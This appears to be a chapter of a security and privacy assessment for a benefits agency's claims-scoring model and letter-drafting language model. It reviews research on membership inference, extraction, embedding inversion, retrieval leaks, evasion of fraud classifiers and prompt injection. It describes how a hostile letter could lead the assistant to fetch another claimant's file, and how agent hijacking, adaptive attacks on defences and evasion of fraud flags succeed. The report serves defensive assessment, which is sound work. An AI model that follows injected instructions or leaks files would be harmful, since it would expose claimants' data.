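In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 5,000 have claims in the training data. A cautious attack correctly flags 10% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 95,000. A loose attack correctly flags 60% of the first group and wrongly flags 40% of the second.

| | Cautious attack | Loose attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the accuracy on the two groups | 55% | 60% |
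| People correctly identified | 500 | 3,000 |
| People wrongly accused | 95 | 38,000 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 84% | 7% |

The loose attack performs better on average, but the members it identifies are so often wrong that its results are nearly useless. The cautious attack exposes 500 people with few mistakes. An assessor should therefore ask what share of members an attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

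Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0. The cautious attack could have an AUC of only 0.55.

### Models trained on tables of personal records

An attack's success rate, even when measured at a low false-positive rate, is an average over people, some of whom may be much easier to identify than others. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient separately. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and compared the models trained on a given patient's data with those that were not. Overall, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was highly effective for a small group of patients in every dataset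 and almost perfect for some.

One of these datasets resembles System A's. It has 418,007 emergency-department records from 201,213 patients, and the models used 64 facts about each visit to predict whether the patient would be admitted to hospital. Records of patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

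People in small groups tended to be the most exposed. A model has few similar cases to learn a general pattern from, so it may fit each person's record more closely. In System A, this could affect a self-employed claimant with six children and a foreign pension. Repeat claimants also face more risk, because an attacker who recognises any one of their claims has identified them.

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, train on millions of simulated tables rather than the agency's records, but they read a table of real, labelled records each time they make a prediction. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested two of them, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, on 1,014 maternal health records. They gave the models 4,000 random halves of the data and observed their confidence on every record. The attack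 used that confidence to infer whether a record was in the half the model had read, and its accuracy approached 100% for the most exposed records.

Both studies give the attacker advantages that few outsiders could match, including many models built on data from the same source. The results show which people a model could expose. The agency should run this kind of test on System A and report the results for the most exposed claimants as well as the average.

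### Whether large language models are less exposed

Researchers have often found that membership inference barely works on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether this was because the attacks were too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, so that they could use 128 reference models per attack. When the models saw each text once and had a standard amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

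The attack worked better when the model was trained on the same data more than once. Against a model with 44 million weights, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Hayes and colleagues also explain that some earlier attacks had looked better than they were because earlier researchers had used older texts as members and newer texts as non-members, so an attack could score well by detecting a text's age.

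Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pre-training and several passes through it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests an attack that tries to tell 10,000 passages used for fine-tuning from 10,000 unseen ones. The attack needs only the public model from before fine-tuning and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to each word, not reference models of its own. It looks at places where the fine-tuned model's best guess is wrong. If the model trained on the passage, the right word will often be more probable there than it was before fine-tuning.

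The table gives the share of training passages that the attack identified in a collection of news articles. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the original weights, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Model | Method | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
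| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA lowered the risk at every model size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting. Results also vary widely with the data and the attack. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different attack that identified 19.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, and 2.6% at a 0.1% rate on another.

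The sceptics are therefore largely right about text that a model is trained on once, among millions of other documents. This gives the agency little reassurance, because its records would more likely enter a model through fine-tuning on a few thousand replies, or through System A's table of claims. The sceptics' conclusion may also not hold for today's largest models, since larger models were easier to attack in Hayes and colleagues' experiments when the amount of training data stayed the same.

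### Extracting memorised text

In a standard extraction test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). A model can sometimes produce a match without having memorised the passage. For example, any model trained on official letters might complete "You have the right to" with "appeal against this decision". *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues that testers should run the same test on similar text that was not in the training data, and count only passages that the model produces with a higher probability than this comparison would explain.

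Successful membership inference does not mean that an attacker can extract the text. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Extraction from commercial models can still succeed on a large scale. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim copies of two entire novels from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That study covered only 14 books, and famous novels, unlike a claimant's letter, probably appear in training data many times.

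In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects the recovery of personal records. They put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the data between 1 and 50 times each, then gave four small language models the text just before each one. Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, produced 46.9% of the values that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none after ten repetitions but 61.7% after 50. A number of repetitions that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

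Noor and colleagues also repeated the same 50 values at different frequencies in Gemma-2-2B. The model produced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. This suggests that removing duplicate documents would help a great deal, but it would not remove the repetition of a claimant's phone number, which may appear in ten different letters. The agency would need to remove or replace the numbers themselves before fine-tuning System B.

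### What protective training achieves and costs

Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with differentially private training at ε = 5. They also tested a version that kept this method's clipping, which limits how far each record can move the weights, but left out the added noise. The table shows how many times a value had to be repeated before a model produced at least half of the values repeated that often. It also shows accuracy on a language task where guessing would score about 33%.

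| Model | Copies, no protection | Copies, clipping only | Accuracy, no protection | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | More than 50 | More than 50 | 54% | 32% |

With ε = 5, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, but accuracy fell sharply. Clipping alone reduced accuracy only slightly but gave unreliable protection. At 50 copies, it raised Gemma-3-1B's extraction rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

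None of the 960 attempts made at 50 copies succeeded, but by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or higher if the attempts were not independent. The differential privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful here, because 50 copies of a value raise its total ε to 250.

VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy when they first trained the model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests detected no memorised training text, though the model was less capable than ones trained without differential privacy. The protection did not extend to data added later. After Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, it produced 45.8% of the values it had been trained on 50 times. Even if System B's supplier offers a model trained with differential privacy, the agency still has to protect any case files it adds.

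Hiding whether a record was in the training data is harder than hiding the record's text. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports membership inference attacks on a language model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned in four ways. Differentially private training with ε = 8 lowered the attacks' average AUC from 0.98 to 0.73 when the fine-tuning data was unlike the model's original training data, and from 1.00 to 0.78 when the two were similar.

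For ε = 0.1, Marek and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 in the benchmark, but differential privacy limits the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.525 at this setting, when δ is negligible. Either the guarantee did not hold for the records they tested, or the attack detected some difference between the two groups other than membership. An assessor who finds such a gap should have someone check the training code and the test before relying on either.

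Alrawajfeh and colleagues built PrivTab, a private foundation model for tables. It condenses the real records into a summary, adds noise once and makes all its predictions from the noisy summary. On 33 datasets, it was more accurate than two standard private methods at moderate to strong privacy levels, and it took about 10 milliseconds to fit instead of minutes. Its privacy guarantee assumes one row per person, so the agency would first have to combine each claimant's claims into one row. Knolle and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary private training, where at ε = 1 some patients with several records were more exposed than the limit for a single record allowed.

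A simpler defence is to show less of the model's output. *TabPATE* (2026) compares attackers who see a tabular model's probabilities with attackers who see only its final labels. The attacks worked better with probabilities, but labels alone still revealed some information about whether a record was in the training data.

Claimants never see System A's scores, so an outsider would have to steal the model or get help from an insider. The agency can make such help less useful by showing caseworkers a flag instead of a precise score. It should also delete old versions of the model, because an attacker could compare scores across versions. For example, if a claim first entered the training data in May, an attacker with the April and May versions could compare their scores for it, much as Ilić and colleagues compared models from before and after fine-tuning.

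### Synthetic data made from real records

The agency might want to give researchers synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Whether this protects claimants depends on how the agency generates the data. SMOTE, a common method, creates a new row by blending two similar real ones. If two claimants have the same rent and incomes of 18,000 and 18,200, the new row might have that rent and an income of 18,100, which nearly matches both claimants. In tests reported in *TabKDE* (2026), the distance from SMOTE's rows to the nearest training record was typically close to zero, which suggests that SMOTE often reproduces real records.

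To test whether a synthetic data generator has copied details of individuals, an assessor sets aside some real records before the generator is built. The assessor then measures how far each synthetic row is from the nearest training record and from the nearest record set aside. If the synthetic rows are consistently closer to the training records, the generator has copied such details. The two sets of real records should be the same size, because a larger set will contain closer matches by chance.

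Passing a similarity check is weak evidence that synthetic data is safe. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) notes that critics have faulted these checks for underestimating the risk. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the synthetic data, not access to the generator. The attacker trains models on the synthetic data to predict each column from the others, then checks how well they predict a real person's details. Unusually small errors suggest that the person was in the original data. The attack identified members of the original data at low false-positive rates.

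Average results can also mislead by hiding differences between records. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* found that membership inference did little better than guessing overall, but that some real records were much closer to synthetic ones than others were.

Differential privacy can limit the risk for everyone, but *TabKDE* found significantly higher error in private generators, even with loose privacy settings. To test a private release, *CoRTeC* (2026) ran four membership attacks on synthetic data made with ε = 2. It also ran them on 900 real training rows labelled as synthetic, to confirm that the attacks could detect outright copying. The agency should include such a check in its own tests.

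### Rebuilding text from a search index

System B finds relevant letters using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages about similar subjects have similar lists. Embeddings look meaningless to a person, so staff might assume that a stolen index of them reveals nothing.

An attacker can often turn embeddings back into text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduces a method in which a model guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and corrects the guess, repeating this several times. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to a commercial embedding model. It recovered 47.4% of a set of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. The rate for claimants' letters could be quite different.

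According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), published attacks require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. If System B uses a commercial embedding model, anyone with an account may have this access. Adding noise to the embeddings can make reconstruction harder, but too much would also make the search less accurate. The agency should protect the index as if it were a copy of the case files, and delete a claimant's embeddings when it deletes the letters.

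### Documents retrieved for the wrong person

Retrieval is probably the larger risk for System B, because a failure can reveal a whole medical letter to someone who knows nothing about the claimant and has no technical skill. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, lists several ordinary causes of such failures, including databases with the wrong permission settings and staff who can access every document.

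How much text a system exposes depends heavily on when it checks permissions. Suppose a caseworker who may open 200 files asks about rent arrears. One design searches all 2 million people's records, fetches the ten closest passages and then removes those the caseworker may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval, cites a test in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The other design checks permissions during the database search, so forbidden passages never leave the database. The survey cites another test in which this lowered leakage between separate groups of users from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

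If the rate had stayed at 0.2%, a test of 1,000 queries would still have shown no leaks about 14% of the time. The better reason to prefer the second design is that an assessor can read the database rule and confirm that it covers every search.

The rule depends on documents being labeled correctly. If staff scan 500,000 letters a year and put 0.1% in the wrong file, the database will release 500 letters to the wrong caseworkers even when it works as designed. A language model could check permissions by reading the documents, but the one in *ARBITER* (2025) was right only 85% of the time. It would be better used to look for misfiled letters than to decide who may see them.

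System B must also check who will receive its reply. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction. A caseworker may be allowed to read things that the claimant may not, such as a fraud investigator's note or the new address of the claimant's former husband. When System B drafts a letter to the claimant, it should retrieve only documents that both she and the caseworker may see. Fine-tuning the model on case files would undermine this rule, because the model could repeat what it had memorised to any user, regardless of that user's database permissions.

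The agency can test these controls by creating 50 fictitious claimants and putting a unique phrase in each one's file. Testers prepare 1,000 questions that closely match these files. They should first ask some of the questions from an account with permission to read the files, to confirm that the search can find them. They then ask all 1,000 from accounts without permission. They should record every passage that reaches the model's input, because the model may receive a restricted letter without quoting it in its draft.

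## Experiments on hostile inputs to classifiers, assistants and agents

An attacker who cannot reach System A's training data or System B's model file can still choose what to write in a claim or a letter. A carefully adjusted claim may avoid being flagged, and a letter may contain text that System B's language model follows as an instruction. Researchers have measured how often both attacks work, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried and what they let the attacker change.

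### The problem an evader has to solve

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe evasion as an optimisation problem. Let M be the model, x the original record and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ satisfies T, and cost(δ) ≤ B.

T is the set of rules that every real record obeys, and B is the attacker's budget. The altered record must make the system give a wrong answer while obeying every rule in T and staying within B.

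An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photograph, but can make far fewer changes to a table of personal data because its values must follow rules. Some rules apply to a single field. For example, the number of children must be a whole number. Other rules link several fields. In a set of bank marketing records that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, a client with no previous contact cannot have a result from an earlier campaign. Public registers add a stricter limit, because the agency takes some fields from other offices and the claimant cannot edit them.

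Suppose a simplified System A scores each claim and flags any that score 50 or more. A false claim scores 58, and the claimant considers four changes.

| Change | Effect on score | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an uneven rent instead of a round one | −6 | 1 |
| Describe work as part-time instead of casual | −4 | 1 |
| Forge a lease with an earlier start date | −9 | 5 |
| Lower the income in the tax register | −20 | Not possible |

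The lowest-effort solution is to make the first two changes, which bring the score to 48 for an effort of 2. If the agency began to check rents with landlords, evasion would become harder without any change to the model, because the claimant would have to forge the lease, which brings the score to 49 for an effort of 5.

An attacker with a copy of System A could calculate these effects directly. Without one, they could file test claims and see which lead to a request for a payslip, or build an imitation of System A and design attacks against that. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such imitations on credit records. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, identified 67.9% of the cases it was meant to catch. Attacks designed against the XGBoost model itself reduced this to 10.3%, and attacks designed against a different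 type of model reduced it to 10.2%. However, the other model was trained on the same dataset, whereas a fraud ring would have to collect its own examples.

### What evasion tests have found

A model's test results can be badly wrong if the attacks produce impossible records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 records to attack a classifier that detects network intrusions. An attack devised for images changed 81.8% of the classifier's answers, but it put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can contain only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues discounted unrealistic records, the rate fell to 0.12%.

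Despite that low figure, the classifier was vulnerable to an attack designed for tables, which changed 89.2% of its answers while keeping the records valid. On Silva and colleagues' robustness scale, which runs from 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case score was 73 with the image attacks and 13 with attacks better suited to tables. Their validity checks cover the format of each field but not every relation between fields, so some of the records that passed may still be impossible.

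Testers can make a similar mistake by running an unrestricted attack and then discarding the invalid results. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with attacks that obey the data's rules from the start. In its loan data, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term. The table shows how many attacks changed the model's answer and produced a valid record, averaged over three runs.

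| How the testers applied the rules | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Enforced the rules during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also locked fields the attacker cannot change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The counts come from datasets of different sizes, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Locking fields nearly eliminated the attacks on payments because the model relied mainly on information that institutions held. On loans, borrowers could still change influential fields such as their stated income and the loan's purpose, and the number of valid attacks rose, partly because every altered record now obeyed the rules.

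The agency should therefore find out how much System A relies on self-declared fields. The type of model may matter less. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of model that detect fraudulent websites from 30 fields. All four were highly accurate on unaltered sites. The study scored each change by the effort it would take an attacker, with one unit for something that could be done within a day and four for something that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic. For each type of model, the easiest successful evasion took a median of two units, and three low-effort fields accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits.

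If a cheap change to one field evades every available model, the developer has to remove that field or make it harder to falsify, because switching models does not help. Allagan and colleagues also tried a set of eight fields, most of them expensive to change. Under the strictest cost assumptions, attackers then had no affordable way to get 17% to 19% of the fraudulent sites past the models that combine many decision trees. The other sites were as cheap to disguise as before, because the set still included the site's security certificate, which an attacker can replace in a day.

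Model type made more difference in Djilani and colleagues' tests than in the website study. A neural network called STG fell from 66.0% to 52.6% under the attack that cut XGBoost to 10.3%. The contrast may arise because Djilani and colleagues restricted the size of the attacker's changes, whereas Allagan and colleagues let the attacker change any field completely for a fixed amount of effort. Benefit claims resemble the second case, since writing a very different rent on a form takes no more effort than writing a slightly different one.

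An evasion rate also needs to be compared with the rate for random changes of the same size. In one test on network traffic in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), designed changes evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time and random ones 26.1%. Against another model, large random changes worked almost as well as designed ones, so the high evasion rate mostly reflected that model's general instability.

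Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked examples. Zeng and colleagues scored a neural network on how well it ranked bad loans above the rest, with higher scores being better. An attack lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.105, but after adversarial training the network scored 0.316 under attack. Clipping extreme input values left the score under attack at 0.105. They used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so a different attack might still succeed.

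None of these experiments used benefit claims. The agency could run its own experiment by taking 200 claims that System A flagged, changing only the self-declared fields, and submitting them through a test copy of the online form. Testers should also send the altered claims through the later checks, because a false rent figure that the model misses may still fail a comparison with the lease.

### How a hostile letter works

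System B's language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. When a caseworker asks for a reply to a letter, the surrounding program joins the agency's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the retrieved documents into this sequence, and the model generates the reply by predicting one token after another. Developers can put labels around the letter to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the model enforces them. Training can make the model more likely to follow the agency's instructions than the letter's, but does not guarantee that it will.

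Suppose a claimant uploads a letter about rent arrears and, in one paragraph, imitates an office procedure to request details from a neighbour's file. The letter has no effect until a caseworker asks for a reply. System B then retrieves it, and the paragraph enters the model's input along with everything else.

The model may ignore the paragraph. If the model follows it, the damage depends on the program around the model. If the model can request more searches and System B's account can open every file, the program will fetch the neighbour's file and the model can quote it in the draft. The caseworker might notice a stranger's name but overlook a subtler change, such as a sentence accepting a late appeal. If System B were an agent that sent its own replies, nobody would read them before they went out. Data can also leave before anyone reads a draft if the program automatically loads an outside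 link, as in EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability that researchers disclosed in 2025.

A forged note in a shared document store could carry such an instruction into many cases, whereas the forged notes discussed earlier contained only false facts.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Prompt injection and SQL injection have the same cause, since both attacks exploit a program that mixes instructions with data. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison can mislead developers about how to defend against prompt injection.

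Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database command separately from the text typed into a web form. The database then handles that text as data, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, so David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, the agency should limit what a successful injection can do and accept that some risk will remain. If it cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

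Security specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built SQL databases into many websites without protection. David C expects that prompt injection could follow the same course if organisations add language models to most of their software before designing for the problem.

### Tests of agents under attack

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across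 data containing an instruction to do something else. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time in the office environment. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model on some of the tasks and measured them on others. Their best attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly how an organisation has set up its agent.

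CAISI also repeated attacks for five harmful tasks, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. This suggests that repetition helped with some tasks but made little difference to others, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have included a success. The tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, so an average can hide a rare success that would do great damage.

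*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, led a model to break its rules.

The organisers also calculated success per user session, which can include several attempts. Direct attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose which attacks to try, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that testing System B only through the caseworker's chat window would miss its greatest weakness.

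The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks, most of which had succeeded in the competition, and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models produced nearly all of them. Because the organisers had picked attacks of proven quality, these figures are the results of a stress test and not an estimate of how often ordinary attackers succeed. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

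About a year after its first tests, CAISI published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which reports on another Gray Swan competition. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so failing at least once could mean one failure or several thousand. CAISI found that the number of failures differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often transferred to weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely.

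The agency can use such comparisons to choose a supplier if they cover the version it will buy. It cannot use the 2025 figures this way now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old. They are more useful as evidence that a model's resistance to known attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

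| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and directs the model to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
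| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-equipped attacker because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, not what resources it would take to beat them. The automated attack on the detectors, for instance, received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. A supplier could object that few claimants have such computing power or feedback. However, Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, some of whom had only limited feedback. Together, the participants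 succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

Detectors can still stop careless attackers and are easy to add to an existing system, but they also block genuine letters. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked like ordinary office text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would raise many more false alarms. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents could cause a different problem for System B, because claimants' letters are full of legitimate requests. A model that ignored these requests might draft a reply that left out a form the claimant had asked for.

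### Designs that limit what a misled model can do

The agency can also assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do afterwards. Drawing on a public discussion between two developers, David C recommends that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While System B processes a claimant's letter, the database would let it open only documents that the claimant may see. The author of a hostile letter could then learn nothing new from the model, however it responded.

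This rule would make System B less useful. A caseworker could no longer ask it to compare the letter with a confidential statement from the landlord. If the input included letters from both the claimant and the landlord, System B could open only documents that both may see, which might be little more than the lease. The caseworker would have to do the rest by hand. The rule also doesn't protect anything beyond confidentiality, so the draft could still wrongly accept a late appeal.

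A second design uses two models to separate trusted from untrusted content. The first reads the letter but has no access to other files or tools. It can only fill in a fixed form with items such as the type of request, a date and an amount, and an ordinary program checks the format of each entry. The second model can open the case file but receives only the form. A hostile paragraph might still lead the first model to enter a wrong date, but it cannot pass an instruction to the second.

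This design loses detail. If a woman writes that she left her home because of violence, her explanation may not fit any field, and the draft would then miss the main point of her letter. A free-text summary would solve this but would also give an attacker a way to reach the second model. The design therefore suits routine letters, such as changes of address, better than complicated ones.

If the agency let System B act as an agent, it could require a person to approve consequential actions. If the system proposed 400 payment changes a day and each took two minutes to check, staff would need over 13 hours to check them all, and people who approve hundreds of correct changes may stop looking closely. If 30 of those changes involved a new bank account, checking only those would take one hour. The approval screen should show the old and new account numbers directly from the payment system, because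 a hostile input that caused a wrong change could also make the model's summary of it misleading.

These restrictions are easier to assess than a detector, since an assessor can read the database rule or try to change a payment without approval. To measure how much the restrictions reduce System B's usefulness, the agency could have it answer 500 genuine old letters with and without each restriction, then count how many drafts caseworkers could send unchanged.

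Detectors can still reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but David C warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. David C also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries. With narrow permissions in place, a refused request for a neighbour's file would warn the agency early and show which letter prompted the request.

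### What a test report must contain

A success rate is of little use without the test conditions. The table lists what an assessor needs to know, with example entries from an invented test of System B.

| Item | Why it matters | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | CAISI's rates varied widely between harmful tasks | Make a draft quote another claimant's file |
| Access and feedback | Knowing MELON's design raised success from 76% to 95% | Testers sent letters and read the replies, but saw no scores or logs |
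| Attempts | 25 attempts raised CAISI's average from 57% to 80% | 40 different letters, each processed 25 times |
| Adaptation | New attacks raised CAISI's rate from 11% to 81% | Two testers spent ten days revising letters that failed |
| Version and settings | Results may not carry over to another model | Model version of 3 November, with retrieval and the detector switched on |
| Judging success | Automated judges make mistakes | Staff read every draft and search log |

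The report should include the number of successes for each goal and specify whether the rate is per attempt, per letter or per session. If none of the 40 letters worked, the 3/n bound should use n = 40 rather than the 1,000 runs, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate automated judges, which are learned models, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. In the invented test, staff check the drafts and search logs from failed attacks as well as successful ones.

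A report on System A should also list the fields that testers changed, explain why a real claimant could change them, and state whether the attack obeyed the form's rules from the start. It should include the success rate of random changes of the same size.

The model version matters most when the agency uses a supplier's online service, because the supplier can replace the model without any action by the agency. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, so that the agency can repeat its tests first.

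## Security incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

Testers choose their own targets and methods, so their success rates do not show what attackers do in practice. To learn that, an assessor needs evidence from systems already in use. This evidence comes from security incidents and from vulnerabilities that people found and reported, often before any known attack.

### Attacks on exposed AI software

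Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of computers. Anyone who can reach a Ray cluster over the network can send it a job containing any code. Ray did not require a password by default, because its developer, Anyscale, expected organisations to run it on closed networks. Many organisations left their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into these clusters since September 2023. The attackers stole passwords and access keys and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

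Other researchers had already reported the missing password check, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, so some scanning tools did not flag it. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second wave of attacks and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but did not establish how many had been breached. If the agency trains System A on a Ray cluster, a clean vulnerability scan is therefore weak evidence that the cluster is secure. The assessor should try to send the cluster a harmless job from outside the agency's network.

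Langflow is a tool for building AI workflows, including retrieval systems like System B, by connecting blocks on a screen. A user can make a workflow public so that other people can run it without an account. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), anyone who sent a request to run a public workflow could attach their own version of it containing Python code, and the server would run that code. An attacker needed only one request and no password. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

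Sources give different dates for it because they record different events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 UTC | An advisory describing the flaw appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 UTC | The security company Sysdig sees the first attempt to exploit it |
| 20 March | The CVE record appears |
| 25 March | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
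| 8 April | CISA's deadline for dealing with the flaw |

An agency that waited for the CVE record would have learned of the flaw about 37 hours after the first attempt to exploit it. One that used all the time CISA allowed would have been open to attack for three weeks. The record's description lists version 1.9.0 as safe, but another part of the record indicates that 1.8.2 is fixed, so an agency running 1.8.2 should upgrade.

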